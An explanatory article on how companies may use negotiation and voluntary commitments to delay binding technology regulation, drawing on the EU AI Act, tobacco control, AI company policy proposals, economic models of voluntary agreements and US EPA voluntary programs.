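# Negotiation as a Delay Tactic in Technology Regulation, and How to Detect It

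## What it means to negotiate for delay

Negotiation as a delay tactic means taking part in talks about a new rule because the talks put the rule off. Typically, a government begins to regulate a product, and the company that sells it answers consultations, sends experts to working groups and perhaps makes a promise about its own conduct. While the talks last, the company carries on much as before. Critics have made this charge against tobacco manufacturers, online advertisers, social media platforms and, most recently, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The companies usually reply that officials who talk to industry write better law, which is sometimes true.

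A *binding rule* is a law, regulation or order that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise about its own conduct, which no authority can enforce as such. A *delay tactic* is a move in talks that a party chooses because it postpones a binding rule, whatever reason the party gives. Hard bargaining differs from a delay tactic because a company can contest every clause and still act in *good faith*, meaning that it intends to reach and keep an agreement.

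### How a binding rule is made, and where talks slow it

Most binding rules go through five stages. An authority proposes a text, consults the people it would affect, adopts a final version, brings it into force and then enforces it. The European Union's AI Act shows how long this can take. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament then rewrote parts of it, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. The last rules for high-risk systems will apply on 2 August 2028, about seven years after the proposal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the European Parliament's researchers.

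Negotiation can slow every stage of regulation. Before there is a proposal, a company can ask officials to wait for better evidence. During consultation, it can ask for more time to comment or file technical objections that officials have to work through. At adoption, a dispute over one clause can hold up the whole text. Once a law is in force, its duties often apply only from a later date, which companies can lobby to postpone. Enforcement can start later still. Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the article on fines for them did not apply until a year later, and a company can spend such a gap discussing with the regulator what compliance means. A company that loses the vote on a law can therefore still delay its effects by years, usually with less public attention.

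### The forms delay takes

Open-ended talks are the simplest form of negotiating for delay. Without a deadline or a draft under discussion, no one can ever say that the talks have failed.

A company can also offer a voluntary code in place of a law, as tobacco companies did with advertising. Officials then have to show that the code does not work before they can argue that a law is necessary, and testing a code fairly takes years. If the code also makes a law less likely ever to pass, the company has achieved *forestalling*, which is worth more to it than delay.

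Requests for further study are hard to refuse because officials nearly always regulate on incomplete evidence. Study can take the place of a rule even when the agency itself does the studying. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace safety rules, had studied silica dust, a cause of crippling lung disease and cancer, since 1974. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported that in April 2012 the agency had yet to publish even a proposed regulation.

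Sometimes the matter moves to another forum. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, and companies that follow these technical specifications are presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament noted that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. EU lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

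That postponement is also an example of the last form, the later start date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Council approved on 29 June 2026, moved the rules for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Bargaining can also bring dates forward. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that lawmakers cut providers' grace period from six months to three for making AI-generated content recognisable. They also gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, so governments can want extra time for themselves too. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had mainly gained time for itself.

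A delay tactic need not involve deceit. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave oil and gas producers 18 more months, until January 2027, to comply with methane rules. The industry had asked for the delay, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Delays Compliance with Methane Rule, Fulfilling Oil and Gas Industry’s Request*. After public comments, the agency moved one of the dates again. The July rule had given operators 120 days to meet a requirement on flaring, the burning of waste gas. In November the agency replaced that with 180 days from the final rule's effective date. Some commenters had wanted even longer, S&P Global reported, but the agency judged 180 days enough to resolve the supply-chain problems they described. Those problems may well have been real, but a later date was worth money to the operators whether or not they were.

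### False negotiation and the outside option

Negotiating for delay becomes deceitful when a party keeps talking about an agreement it does not want. James Wallihan described this practice in a 1998 article, *Negotiating to Avoid Agreement*. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) developed a more explicit theory, defining *false negotiation* as taking part in talks with no intention of reaching agreement within their time frame. Kang's *Insincere Negotiations* (2018) uses a wider term for feigning interest in a deal to pursue some other goal, such as stalling for time, learning about a competitor or extracting a better offer from someone else.

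The theory starts from the *outside option*, what a party expects to get if the talks produce no agreement. Negotiation textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It might mean going to court, buying from another supplier or sitting out a strike. Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, treats it as the minimum test of any deal, meaning that a party should not accept something worse. A false negotiator believes that the outside option beats anything the other side could realistically offer now. Glozman and colleagues relay Wallihan's account that such a party expects to gain no more from an agreement than from continued disagreement.

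A party negotiating for delay stays in the talks because its outside option lasts only as long as the talks do. Glozman and colleagues give the example of a company facing a demanding regulator who is near the end of a term in office. The company expects a softer successor, so it does not want a deal today. But if it walks out, the present regulator may push for harsher legislation or reach a deal with a competitor, leaving nothing to negotiate with the successor.

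Let *W* be the value to the company of talking on without agreeing, *A* the value of the best agreement now on offer, and *B* the value of an open breakdown. False negotiation is the company's best option when *W* is greater than both *A* and *B*. If *A* is greater, the company should sign. If *B* is at least as good as *W*, it can leave. *B* depends heavily on the *regulatory threat*, meaning the probability, as the company sees it, that an authority will impose a binding rule if talks fail. When the threat is close to zero, a breakdown does the company almost no harm and it has little reason to fake interest, so false negotiation is to be expected where the company takes the threat seriously.

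A false negotiator has to obstruct enough to avoid a deal while staying friendly enough to keep the other side from walking out. Sincere negotiators also mix toughness with goodwill, so this behavior reveals little about whether a party wants an agreement.

According to the theory, false negotiators must think they are unlikely to be exposed, or that the damage to their reputation would be tolerable. Glozman and colleagues suggest that people may therefore try it less often on partners they expect to meet again. A large technology company will deal with its regulators for decades, which should discourage the practice somewhat, though a company that expects new officials after the next election has less to fear. The theory also allows for intentions to change midway, since a party that came to agree may find that stalling suits it better, or one that came to stall may get an offer it wants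 to accept. The label therefore describes a party's conduct over some period rather than its character.

### What delay is worth

Suppose a rule will cost a firm $200 million a year, which the firm pays at the start of each year. Money later is worth less than money now, and the firm discounts it at 8% a year, so $200 million due in one year counts as $200 million ÷ 1.08, or about $185 million today. If talks put the rule off for three years, the firm escapes the first three payments:

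$$200 + \frac{200}{1.08} + \frac{200}{1.08^2} \approx 200 + 185.2 + 171.5 \approx 557 \text{ million dollars.}$$

Suppose the talks cost $20 million a year for lawyers, experts and travel, or about $56 million over three years, discounted in the same way. The firm gets back ten dollars for each dollar it spends on the talks, so they break even if they have a one-in-ten chance of winning the three-year delay.

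The same figures show how much a regulator would have to concede to make signing attractive. In today's money, a permanent rule costs the firm $2,700 million if it starts today. If it starts after three years of talks, it costs about $2,143 million, plus $56 million for the talks. A milder rule that starts today is better for the firm than stalling only if it costs less than about $163 million a year. The regulator would have to cut the rule's annual burden by nearly a fifth just to match stalling, assuming the firm is sure that stalling will work.

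Delay saves the most money when a rule imposes a cost every year, as a limit on a profitable line of business does. If the rule instead required a single purchase of $1 billion, a three-year delay would save only the return on that money, about $206 million.

The EPA (2025) estimated that postponing its methane deadlines would save $750 million between 2028 and 2039, at a 3% discount rate, or $81 million a year. That total covers a whole industry with hundreds of thousands of sites. The agency attributed the saving to the extra time states received to submit their plans.

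The savings from delay can't distinguish a firm that is negotiating only to delay from one that sincerely wants an agreement, because both save the same $200 million for each year the talks run on. The size of the savings can help an observer decide which firms to watch, since a firm with $557 million at stake deserves closer watching than one with $5 million. To tell whether a firm is sincere, the observer also needs evidence of what it planned or how it behaved.

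### Intent and effect

Whether a party wanted delay and whether delay occurred are separate questions, but people often use evidence about one to answer the other. Failed talks are a common example. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement. In 44% of cases neither side had wanted that result, in 39% one side had, and in 17% both had. These figures rely on people's recollections, and talks with regulators may differ, but the figures are reason enough not to infer from failed talks alone that a party planned the failure.

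Sometimes a party wants delay and gets it. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's nuclear talks with European governments before becoming president, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its Isfahan facility during the talks and finished the work there "by creating a calm environment". The remark is unusually direct evidence of how Iran used the time. But Rouhani said this after the event, and negotiators have reasons to present slow talks as a clever plan.

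A party that wants delay does not always get it. When Glozman and colleagues ran a simulated negotiation in which nine companies stood to gain by avoiding a deal, two signed one anyway and the government side walked out on two others.

Long delays can also occur without any party to talks having sought them. OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to issue each of its safety and health standards from 1981 to 2010, and more than seven years on average, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Experts and officials blamed extra procedural steps, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. Companies may have lobbied for some of those procedures, and they bring many of the lawsuits that make an agency cautious, so it is more accurate to call the delay of a single standard unintended than the slowness of the whole system.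 Still, a seven-year wait alone is not grounds for suspecting anyone in particular.

In some talks, nobody seems to have wanted delay, and there was little. While EU lawmakers were postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, they added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about five months after the Council's approval.

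## The view that voluntary talks are mostly a way to stall

Some critics believe that talks about voluntary commitments mostly serve to delay binding rules. The belief is strongest in public health, because tobacco companies spent decades offering governments such commitments. In *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health* (2000), Saloojee and Dagli wrote that when a law looks unavoidable, the industry's "first line of defence is to offer a voluntary agreement". They thought these agreements fail because "they are not intended to succeed". Penalties are weak or missing, and the wording is loose enough for the industry to interpret in its own favor. A code might ban advertising aimed at children, for example, but still let companies sponsor rock concerts.

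Saloojee and Dagli were just as suspicious of dialogue. After the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted in 1999 to go ahead with a tobacco treaty, companies objected that no one had consulted them. Saloojee and Dagli replied that the industry "seeks dialogue in order to promote inaction".

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, has applied the argument to AI. Its 2023 study of lobbying over the AI Act, *Byte by byte*, ends with a call to keep large technology companies away from lawmakers, as governments have done with tobacco companies.

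In the United States, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has criticized self-regulation in essays for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, from September 2026, considers how to make AI labs decide in the public interest. Wheeler gave his reason for doubting self-regulation in *The empty national AI policy framework*: "Power does not regulate itself." An earlier Brookings essay, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit unless enforceable standards apply to all of them. A company could sign a code sincerely and still drop it once a rival gained by ignoring it, so Wheeler's objection to voluntary commitments would stand even if no company were stalling.

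### The argument and its weak points

Put together, the critics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A firm gains from each year without a binding rule.
2. A voluntary code occupies the place that a law would take.
3. Talks give firms access to officials and early knowledge of drafts.
4. Officials who have invested in talks are slow to declare that they have failed.
5. Governments should therefore legislate first and consult firms only on the details.

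Most firms gain from delay, as in the example of the company that escapes $557 million in costs. But a company may also want a rule early if the rule would hurt its rivals more. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that AI developers may want regulation to protect their market position and keep out newcomers. That reading is also cynical, but it contradicts the charge of stalling, because a law can't keep out competitors until it is passed.

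It is harder to establish whether a code takes the place of a law. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* points out that in the United States this could take a long time. The commitments were in place where a law might have been, but Congress might not have passed one anyway. In Europe, Google's chief executive and an EU commissioner announced a voluntary "AI Pact" in 2023 as a stopgap until the AI Act. The Act became law the following year, so the pact at least did not prevent it. Lawmakers were already considering a proposal, which probably made it harder for a voluntary pact to replace a law.

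A voluntary code can also become the model for a law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of airlines, whose voluntary practices later formed the basis of federal rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* describes this process as a danger, because rules that an industry wrote for itself can become law without democratic scrutiny. The public then gets a law, perhaps sooner than it otherwise would, but one that reflects the industry's preferences.

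The evidence on access is much stronger. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI that year, two-thirds of them with industry. Companies also learned of drafts early. A plan for tiered regulation of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other applications build) became public on 17 October 2023, but a Microsoft position paper dated 13 October already argued that the law should cover only the most capable tier.

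Microsoft, though, used its early knowledge to ask for a narrower rule, not a later one. The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, was similar. It had nearly 1,000 participants, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach". Covering the same research, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the text.

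The code came out after its planned date of May 2025. Companies also asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself, but the Commission refused at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The duties for general-purpose models then applied on schedule. On this record, access helped companies more with the content of the rules than with their timing. The effect on content is partly an inference, because France and Germany had their own AI companies to protect and also wanted lighter rules.

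The claim that officials are slow to admit failure has the least evidence behind it. It is plausible, because an official who declares that two years of talks have failed also admits to having wasted two years. Saloojee and Dagli quote Senator Robert Kennedy, who said in 1967 that the country had "witnessed a charade of purported self-regulation for some years". His remark implies that the authorities had let the tobacco codes run on too long, but not that their own investment in the codes was the reason. In a counterexample from late 2023, the European Parliament's negotiators had put months into talks on the AI Act but still walked out of a meeting when France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Their opponents, however, were governments and not companies.

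### Legislating first

Tobacco control rules already reflect a version of the critics' conclusion. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), the treaty's guidelines urge officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and to do so openly. They also tell governments to reject voluntary arrangements that companies offer as a substitute for enforceable measures.

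The AI Act is a fair test of legislating first, because the EU passed the law and left many details for later. The rules for general-purpose models arrived on time, but those for high-risk systems did not. Before lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* had compared the Commission's plan to reopen its digital laws with the positions of technology companies and their associations. Lawmakers can evidently reopen a law they have passed, but a company that wants delay then needs them to pass an amendment, whereas before the law passed it needed only their inaction.

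Consulting on details can also favor the companies with the most resources. One participant in European standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work takes hours every week, which most non-profit groups cannot spare, while large companies have whole teams for it.

A weak law can also do harm. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosures and then stops states from requiring more. Such *preemption*, in which a national law overrides state or local ones, could leave the public less protected than a delay would.

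Several critics of self-regulation are still open to talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse" but also propose a structure for safety talks. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal for common standards if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which six AI companies signed, needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

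### Is tobacco a fair model for AI?

The obvious objection to comparing AI companies with tobacco companies is that no cigarette is safe. A government that wants better public health wants people to smoke less, so a successful policy shrinks the industry. The tobacco treaty's guidelines therefore treat the conflict between the industry's interests and public health as irreconcilable. Most governments, by contrast, want AI companies to sell useful products, and they need those companies' technical knowledge to write workable rules.

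The critics can answer that the comparison is about incentives and tactics, which don't depend on how harmful the product is. This answer justifies suspicion of a voluntary offer, but not the exclusion that Corporate Europe Observatory wants. Exclusion makes sense when officials have nothing to gain from the industry's cooperation, which is much less true of AI than of cigarettes.

Another objection is that some AI companies ask for regulation. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. In December, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the three companies had pleaded on the same day for strict limits.

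Saloojee and Dagli note that the US tobacco industry also eventually accepted warning labels on cigarette packets, partly to avoid tougher state laws and partly because the labels helped it in court, where it could argue that a smoker who had read the warning had accepted the risk. AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* similarly accuses technology companies of supporting some measures to head off bolder ones.

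Critics mainly reply that companies give up nothing by calling for regulation in general terms until a specific bill is at stake. California's SB 1047 originally proposed a new state division with power to set and enforce standards for AI developers. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* records that industry opposed the bill and that the bill changed dramatically.

### What five AI companies say they want

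The most useful test of the companies' requests is how specific they are. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers in November. The table shows its findings on the checks a new model should face.

| Company | Check on a new model | Power to block its release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, with safeguards such as random assignment of assessors |
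| OpenAI | An existing federal center becomes the main testing body | Not addressed | Yes, every state law should require them |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No discretionary power | Yes, yearly, at first mainly on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 statement) | A new regulator licenses models and data centers | Yes, through the license | Only as part of licensing |
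| Meta | No review before release, but the government gets access to partly trained models | No | Not mentioned |

Google's proposal resembles one that its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, published in July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Hassabis modeled his proposal on the self-regulatory body that US brokerage firms fund and a federal regulator supervises. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

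The companies also differ on state laws. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. OpenAI would use state laws as a bridge to a national standard, and Google takes no explicit position.

So the claim that AI companies want regulation is true only in a loose sense. Two of the five companies have asked for a body that could block a release, and one of those requests, Microsoft's, is three years old. A text that all five would sign today would probably have to leave out that power.

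Microsoft's record also gives the critics some support. In the year it proposed licensing, it asked EU governments to remove references to independent experts from the planned duties on foundation models. A Dutch member of the European Parliament told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft staff had pushed for voluntary commitments over mandatory ones in March of that year. A company can consistently want a license in one country and oppose a clause in another, but Microsoft's general statements were a poor guide to its positions on draft legislation.

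Anthropic's proposal is harder to dismiss because it specifies what power the agency should have and when the agency should use it. Legislators could quote it against the company if it later opposed a similar bill. But publishing a proposal takes little effort. Spending money and political goodwill to pass a bill with penalties would be a better *costly signal*, an act that a party seeking only delay would find hard to imitate.

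### What the evidence has to settle

The dispute comes down to four questions of fact, and a reader could accept the critics' answer to one and reject it on another.

1. Do firms intend delay? The best evidence would be what companies wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it. If most firms do want an agreement, governments have less reason to avoid talks and more reason to put deadlines on them.
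2. Does voluntary action weaken demand for law? If a code satisfies voters and legislators, even a sincere one can cost the public a binding rule. If demand holds up, governments can accept the code and keep legislating.
3. Do talks really postpone law? Since rules are often late anyway, the comparison that matters is with what would have happened if the talks had never taken place.
4. Can outsiders tell delay from hard bargaining while the talks are still going on? If they can, a government can deal with each company according to its conduct. Otherwise it needs one set of precautions for all of them, including those that negotiate in good faith.

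## The case for negotiating first, and the case for waiting

The critics want governments to legislate first and consult afterwards. Some of their opponents want governments to negotiate first, because companies that fear a law may meet some of its requirements years before it could pass. Others want governments to wait, because lawmakers who act early may misjudge the technology and pass a law that proves hard to change. People often hold both positions, but negotiating first works only if companies believe that a law will follow when talks fail. Someone who thinks any early law would be a mistake has little reason to want companies to believe that.

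### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

The best-known argument for starting softly is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *enforcement pyramid*, proposed in 1992. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes their model as arguably the most influential account of regulatory enforcement in recent years. A regulator starts at the base, which is wide because most cases should end there, and tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and at the top it takes away the company's license. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

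Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion alone fails with companies that obey only when it pays, while punishment alone is expensive and antagonizes companies that would have cooperated. They remarked that a punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. A regulator rarely knows in advance which kind of company it faces, so it begins gently and chooses its next step based on how the company responds.

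Negotiating first depends on the penalties a regulator can fall back on. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", provided they also have a range of smaller ones. If closing a factory is the only penalty available, a regulator will hardly ever use it, and companies know that.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government first invites an industry to regulate itself and moves to stricter forms of regulation if the results are poor. Braithwaite was a part-time member of Australia's Trade Practices Commission, which worked this way. In 1989 a business magazine used the headline "Self-regulate or else" to sum up the message of the commission's chairman.

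Regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out even with a full set of penalties. For a new technology, there may be no penalties because no law covers it yet, so the top of the pyramid is only the chance that a legislature will pass one.

### How good a deal a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) uses an economic model to show how much that chance matters in negotiations. In the model, a polluter and a regulator can either agree on a voluntary cut or leave the matter to the legislature. Segerson and Miceli published a journal article on the subject, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in 1998.

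Suppose a law would make a company cut its pollution by 100 tonnes at a cost of $100 million, and that the law has a 40% chance of passing. Without a deal, the company's expected cost is 0.4 × $100 million = $40 million. It should accept any deal that costs less than $40 million and prevents the law from passing.

The regulator can expect 0.4 × 100 = 40 tonnes from the legislature, so it wants at least 40 tonnes from a deal. A voluntary agreement lets the company choose its own methods, which Segerson and Miceli count among its main advantages. If this freedom lowers the cost of each tonne from $1 million to $0.8 million, 40 tonnes costs the company $32 million and 50 tonnes costs $40 million, which is what it can expect to pay if it waits. Any deal between 40 and 50 tonnes therefore leaves both sides better off than waiting for the legislature. Where in that range they settle depends on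 their bargaining power.

If the law's probability rises to 0.8, the range becomes 80 to 100 tonnes, so the deal could achieve as much as the law. If the probability is only 0.1, the company will agree to at most 12.5 tonnes. Segerson and Miceli's general results follow the same pattern. With a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and a stronger threat usually brings a larger cut.

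A deal can also take effect while a law is still in committee and show legislators what is practical, as US airlines' voluntary practices did before they became federal rules. So someone who eventually wants a binding rule can still want a deal now.

Segerson and Miceli found that agreement is less likely with several companies, because each may leave the effort to the others. Suppose keeping the deal costs each company $36 million, and a law would cost each $100 million. If one company breaks the deal and the chance of a law rises by only five percentage points, that company saves $36 million and adds $5 million to its expected costs. If every company reasons this way, the deal fails.

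### Whether the threat outlasts the signature

So far the probability of a law has been fixed, as it is in Segerson and Miceli's model. Suppose instead that a weak deal costing the company $15 million lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, because legislators think someone is dealing with the problem. If a later law would still cost the full $100 million, the company's expected cost is now

$$15 + 0.1 \times 100 = 25 \text{ million dollars,}$$

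down from $40 million. At $0.8 million a tonne, the deal pays for about 19 tonnes. Counting the remaining chance of a law, the public can expect about 27 tonnes instead of 40, and only 10 if the company breaks its promise. The company has forestalled the law, and the public has exchanged a fair chance of a binding rule for a weak promise.

Forestalling can work even when nobody is fooled, according to Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. In their model, a company first decides how much to clean up on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, campaigns for a law. The harder it campaigns, the likelier the law is to pass. It stops when raising the probability a little further would cost more than it is worth:

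$$\gamma'(p) = U(q^*) - U(r).$$

Here *p* is the probability of the law and γ′(*p*) is the cost of raising it slightly. *U*(*q*\*) is the value to the public of the ideal law, and *U*(*r*) is the value of what the company has already done. The more the company has done, the less there is to gain from a law, so the regulator puts in less effort.

Suppose the ideal law is worth 100 to the public, and the regulator must spend 125*p*² in staff time and political favors to give it a probability *p* of passing. If the company has done nothing, the regulator raises the probability to 0.4. If the company has already taken steps worth 30, the regulator raises it only to 0.28. The company then enters the talks under a weaker threat and can hold out for an easier deal.

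Fleckinger and Glachant found that this early action leaves the public worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. They concluded that whether governments should give up voluntary agreements depends on who has the stronger bargaining position. The result also depends on what the regulator can influence. When they assumed the regulator could change the law's strictness but not its chance of passing, the company's early action left the public neither better nor worse off.

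Their mechanism probably can't explain the full fall from 0.4 to 0.1. With the numbers above, the company would first have to do something worth 75 out of 100. A program that delivers a fifth of what the law would could weaken the threat that much only if legislators or voters greatly overrated it. Researchers have tested that possibility in opinion experiments.

Even after a good deal is signed, the threat of a law has to remain, because the company can still break its promise. Suppose a deal for 45 tonnes costs the company $36 million. If breaking it would bring back the 0.4 chance of a law, a breach has an expected cost of $40 million, and the company does better to keep its word. If legislators have moved on and the chance is only 0.1, the expected cost falls to $10 million, and the company does better to break the deal.

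Slow lawmaking also weakens the threat. If detecting the breach and passing the law would take five years, the expected $40 million is worth only about $27 million today at a discount rate of 8%, and breaking the deal is profitable. Using a formal model, Glachant (2007) found that such unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation if neither side discounts the future heavily and lobbying in Congress is very effective. Where lobbyists can usually weaken or block a law, even an unreliable agreement may be the better choice.

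Some evidence from Europe suggests that the threat of legislation fades. Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined environmental self-regulation in two industries. The threat made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once they had averted legislation, they carried out their commitments under only weak government control. The two industries then performed differently, which Heritier and Eckert attributed to market incentives. This is what one would expect if companies now had a reason to keep their promises because of the market and no longer because of the threat of a law.

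The threat of legislation does not always fade. Germany, for example, legislated on illegal posts after its talks with social media platforms. But a credible threat is not always enough to produce self-regulation. Meyer describes its failure in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road, even though the industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the process. One possible explanation is that companies left the effort to one another.

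### What American environmental programs achieved

The United States has tried large voluntary environmental programs both with and without the prospect of a law. In 1991 the EPA started the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The targets were unenforceable. The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined.

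Participants' releases fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, against 43% for companies that stayed out. This comparison can mislead, because companies that were going to clean up anyway may have been more likely to join. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to correct for that using data on 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that the program reduced participants' releases by more than 45% of their average 1990 level, with 70% to 85% of the effect coming in the first year.

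Innes and Sam also found that lighter enforcement was a reason to join, although the EPA had said participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. By 1995, joining had lowered the rate of inspections by about 26% and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. An enforcement action in the two years before the program made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. Innes and Sam took this as support for the idea that some companies wanted to head off stricter rules.

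Other researchers have found smaller effects, or none. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews the studies. One concluded that companies had made most of the reductions before the program began and joined to claim the credit. Another found benefits in the chemical industry only when it counted two ozone-depleting substances that an international treaty was already phasing out.

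Innes and Sam partly answer the charge about credit. In their data, participants had cut their releases by 18.5% before the program, while nonparticipants had cut theirs by 35.5%. But a large first-year effect could still mean that companies were carrying out earlier plans. The program probably reduced pollution, though perhaps by less than Innes and Sam estimated.

Researchers also disagree about whether a law was in prospect. Coglianese and Nash point out that the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, saw no substantial threat. The EPA officials they interviewed did not mention one as important to the program's creation. They wrote that, by most accounts, the program grew out of requests from large polluters. These companies had suffered bad publicity after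 Congress made companies report their toxic releases, and they wanted recognition for reducing them. Both accounts can be right, because officials may start a program for different reasons than companies have for joining it, but the announced plans are the better evidence of what companies had to fear.

The EPA's later flagship program, Performance Track, offered public recognition and lighter oversight to facilities that promised to do more than the law required. Coglianese and Nash report that it had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of potential members. The EPA's inspector general found that many did not meet their commitments. Some had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average, yet membership made them a low priority for routine inspections. A regulator can therefore watch a company less closely because of promises the company is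 not keeping.

The climate programs of the 1990s had no serious threat behind them. Lyon and Maxwell recount that President Clinton proposed an energy tax in early 1993. A coalition of 1,400 lobbies fought it, and by June the White House had withdrawn it. The climate strategy that followed in October relied on subsidies and voluntary programs. It aimed to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but failed.

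Companies joined these programs largely for practical help. Johnson & Johnson, for example, got technical advice, free software and a database of electric motors. This help had little lasting effect on emissions in the programs researchers have measured. According to Coglianese and Nash, studies of one program, Climate Challenge, found no difference in emission reductions between participants and other companies. The effect of another, Climate Wise, lasted two years at most.

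The climate case fits the critics' account less well than it first seems. Industry lobbying defeated the tax before the voluntary programs existed, so the programs did not replace a law that was about to pass. They might have made a later attempt harder, but the tax's defeat is not enough to show that.

Coglianese and Nash concluded that voluntary programs work best when government checks companies' claims and mandatory rules are a real prospect. They found that the effects are usually small even then. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) cites several scholars who also think a strong threat makes voluntary approaches more effective.

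Evidence from poorer countries supports the same conclusion. Mexico tried a voluntary program for its tanneries because it could not enforce mandatory rules, and the same weakness undermined the program. Chile's agreements with industry did better. They included clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties, and had relatively strong environmental regulation behind them.

### When waiting is worth the harm

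The case for waiting starts from the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can redirect it fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

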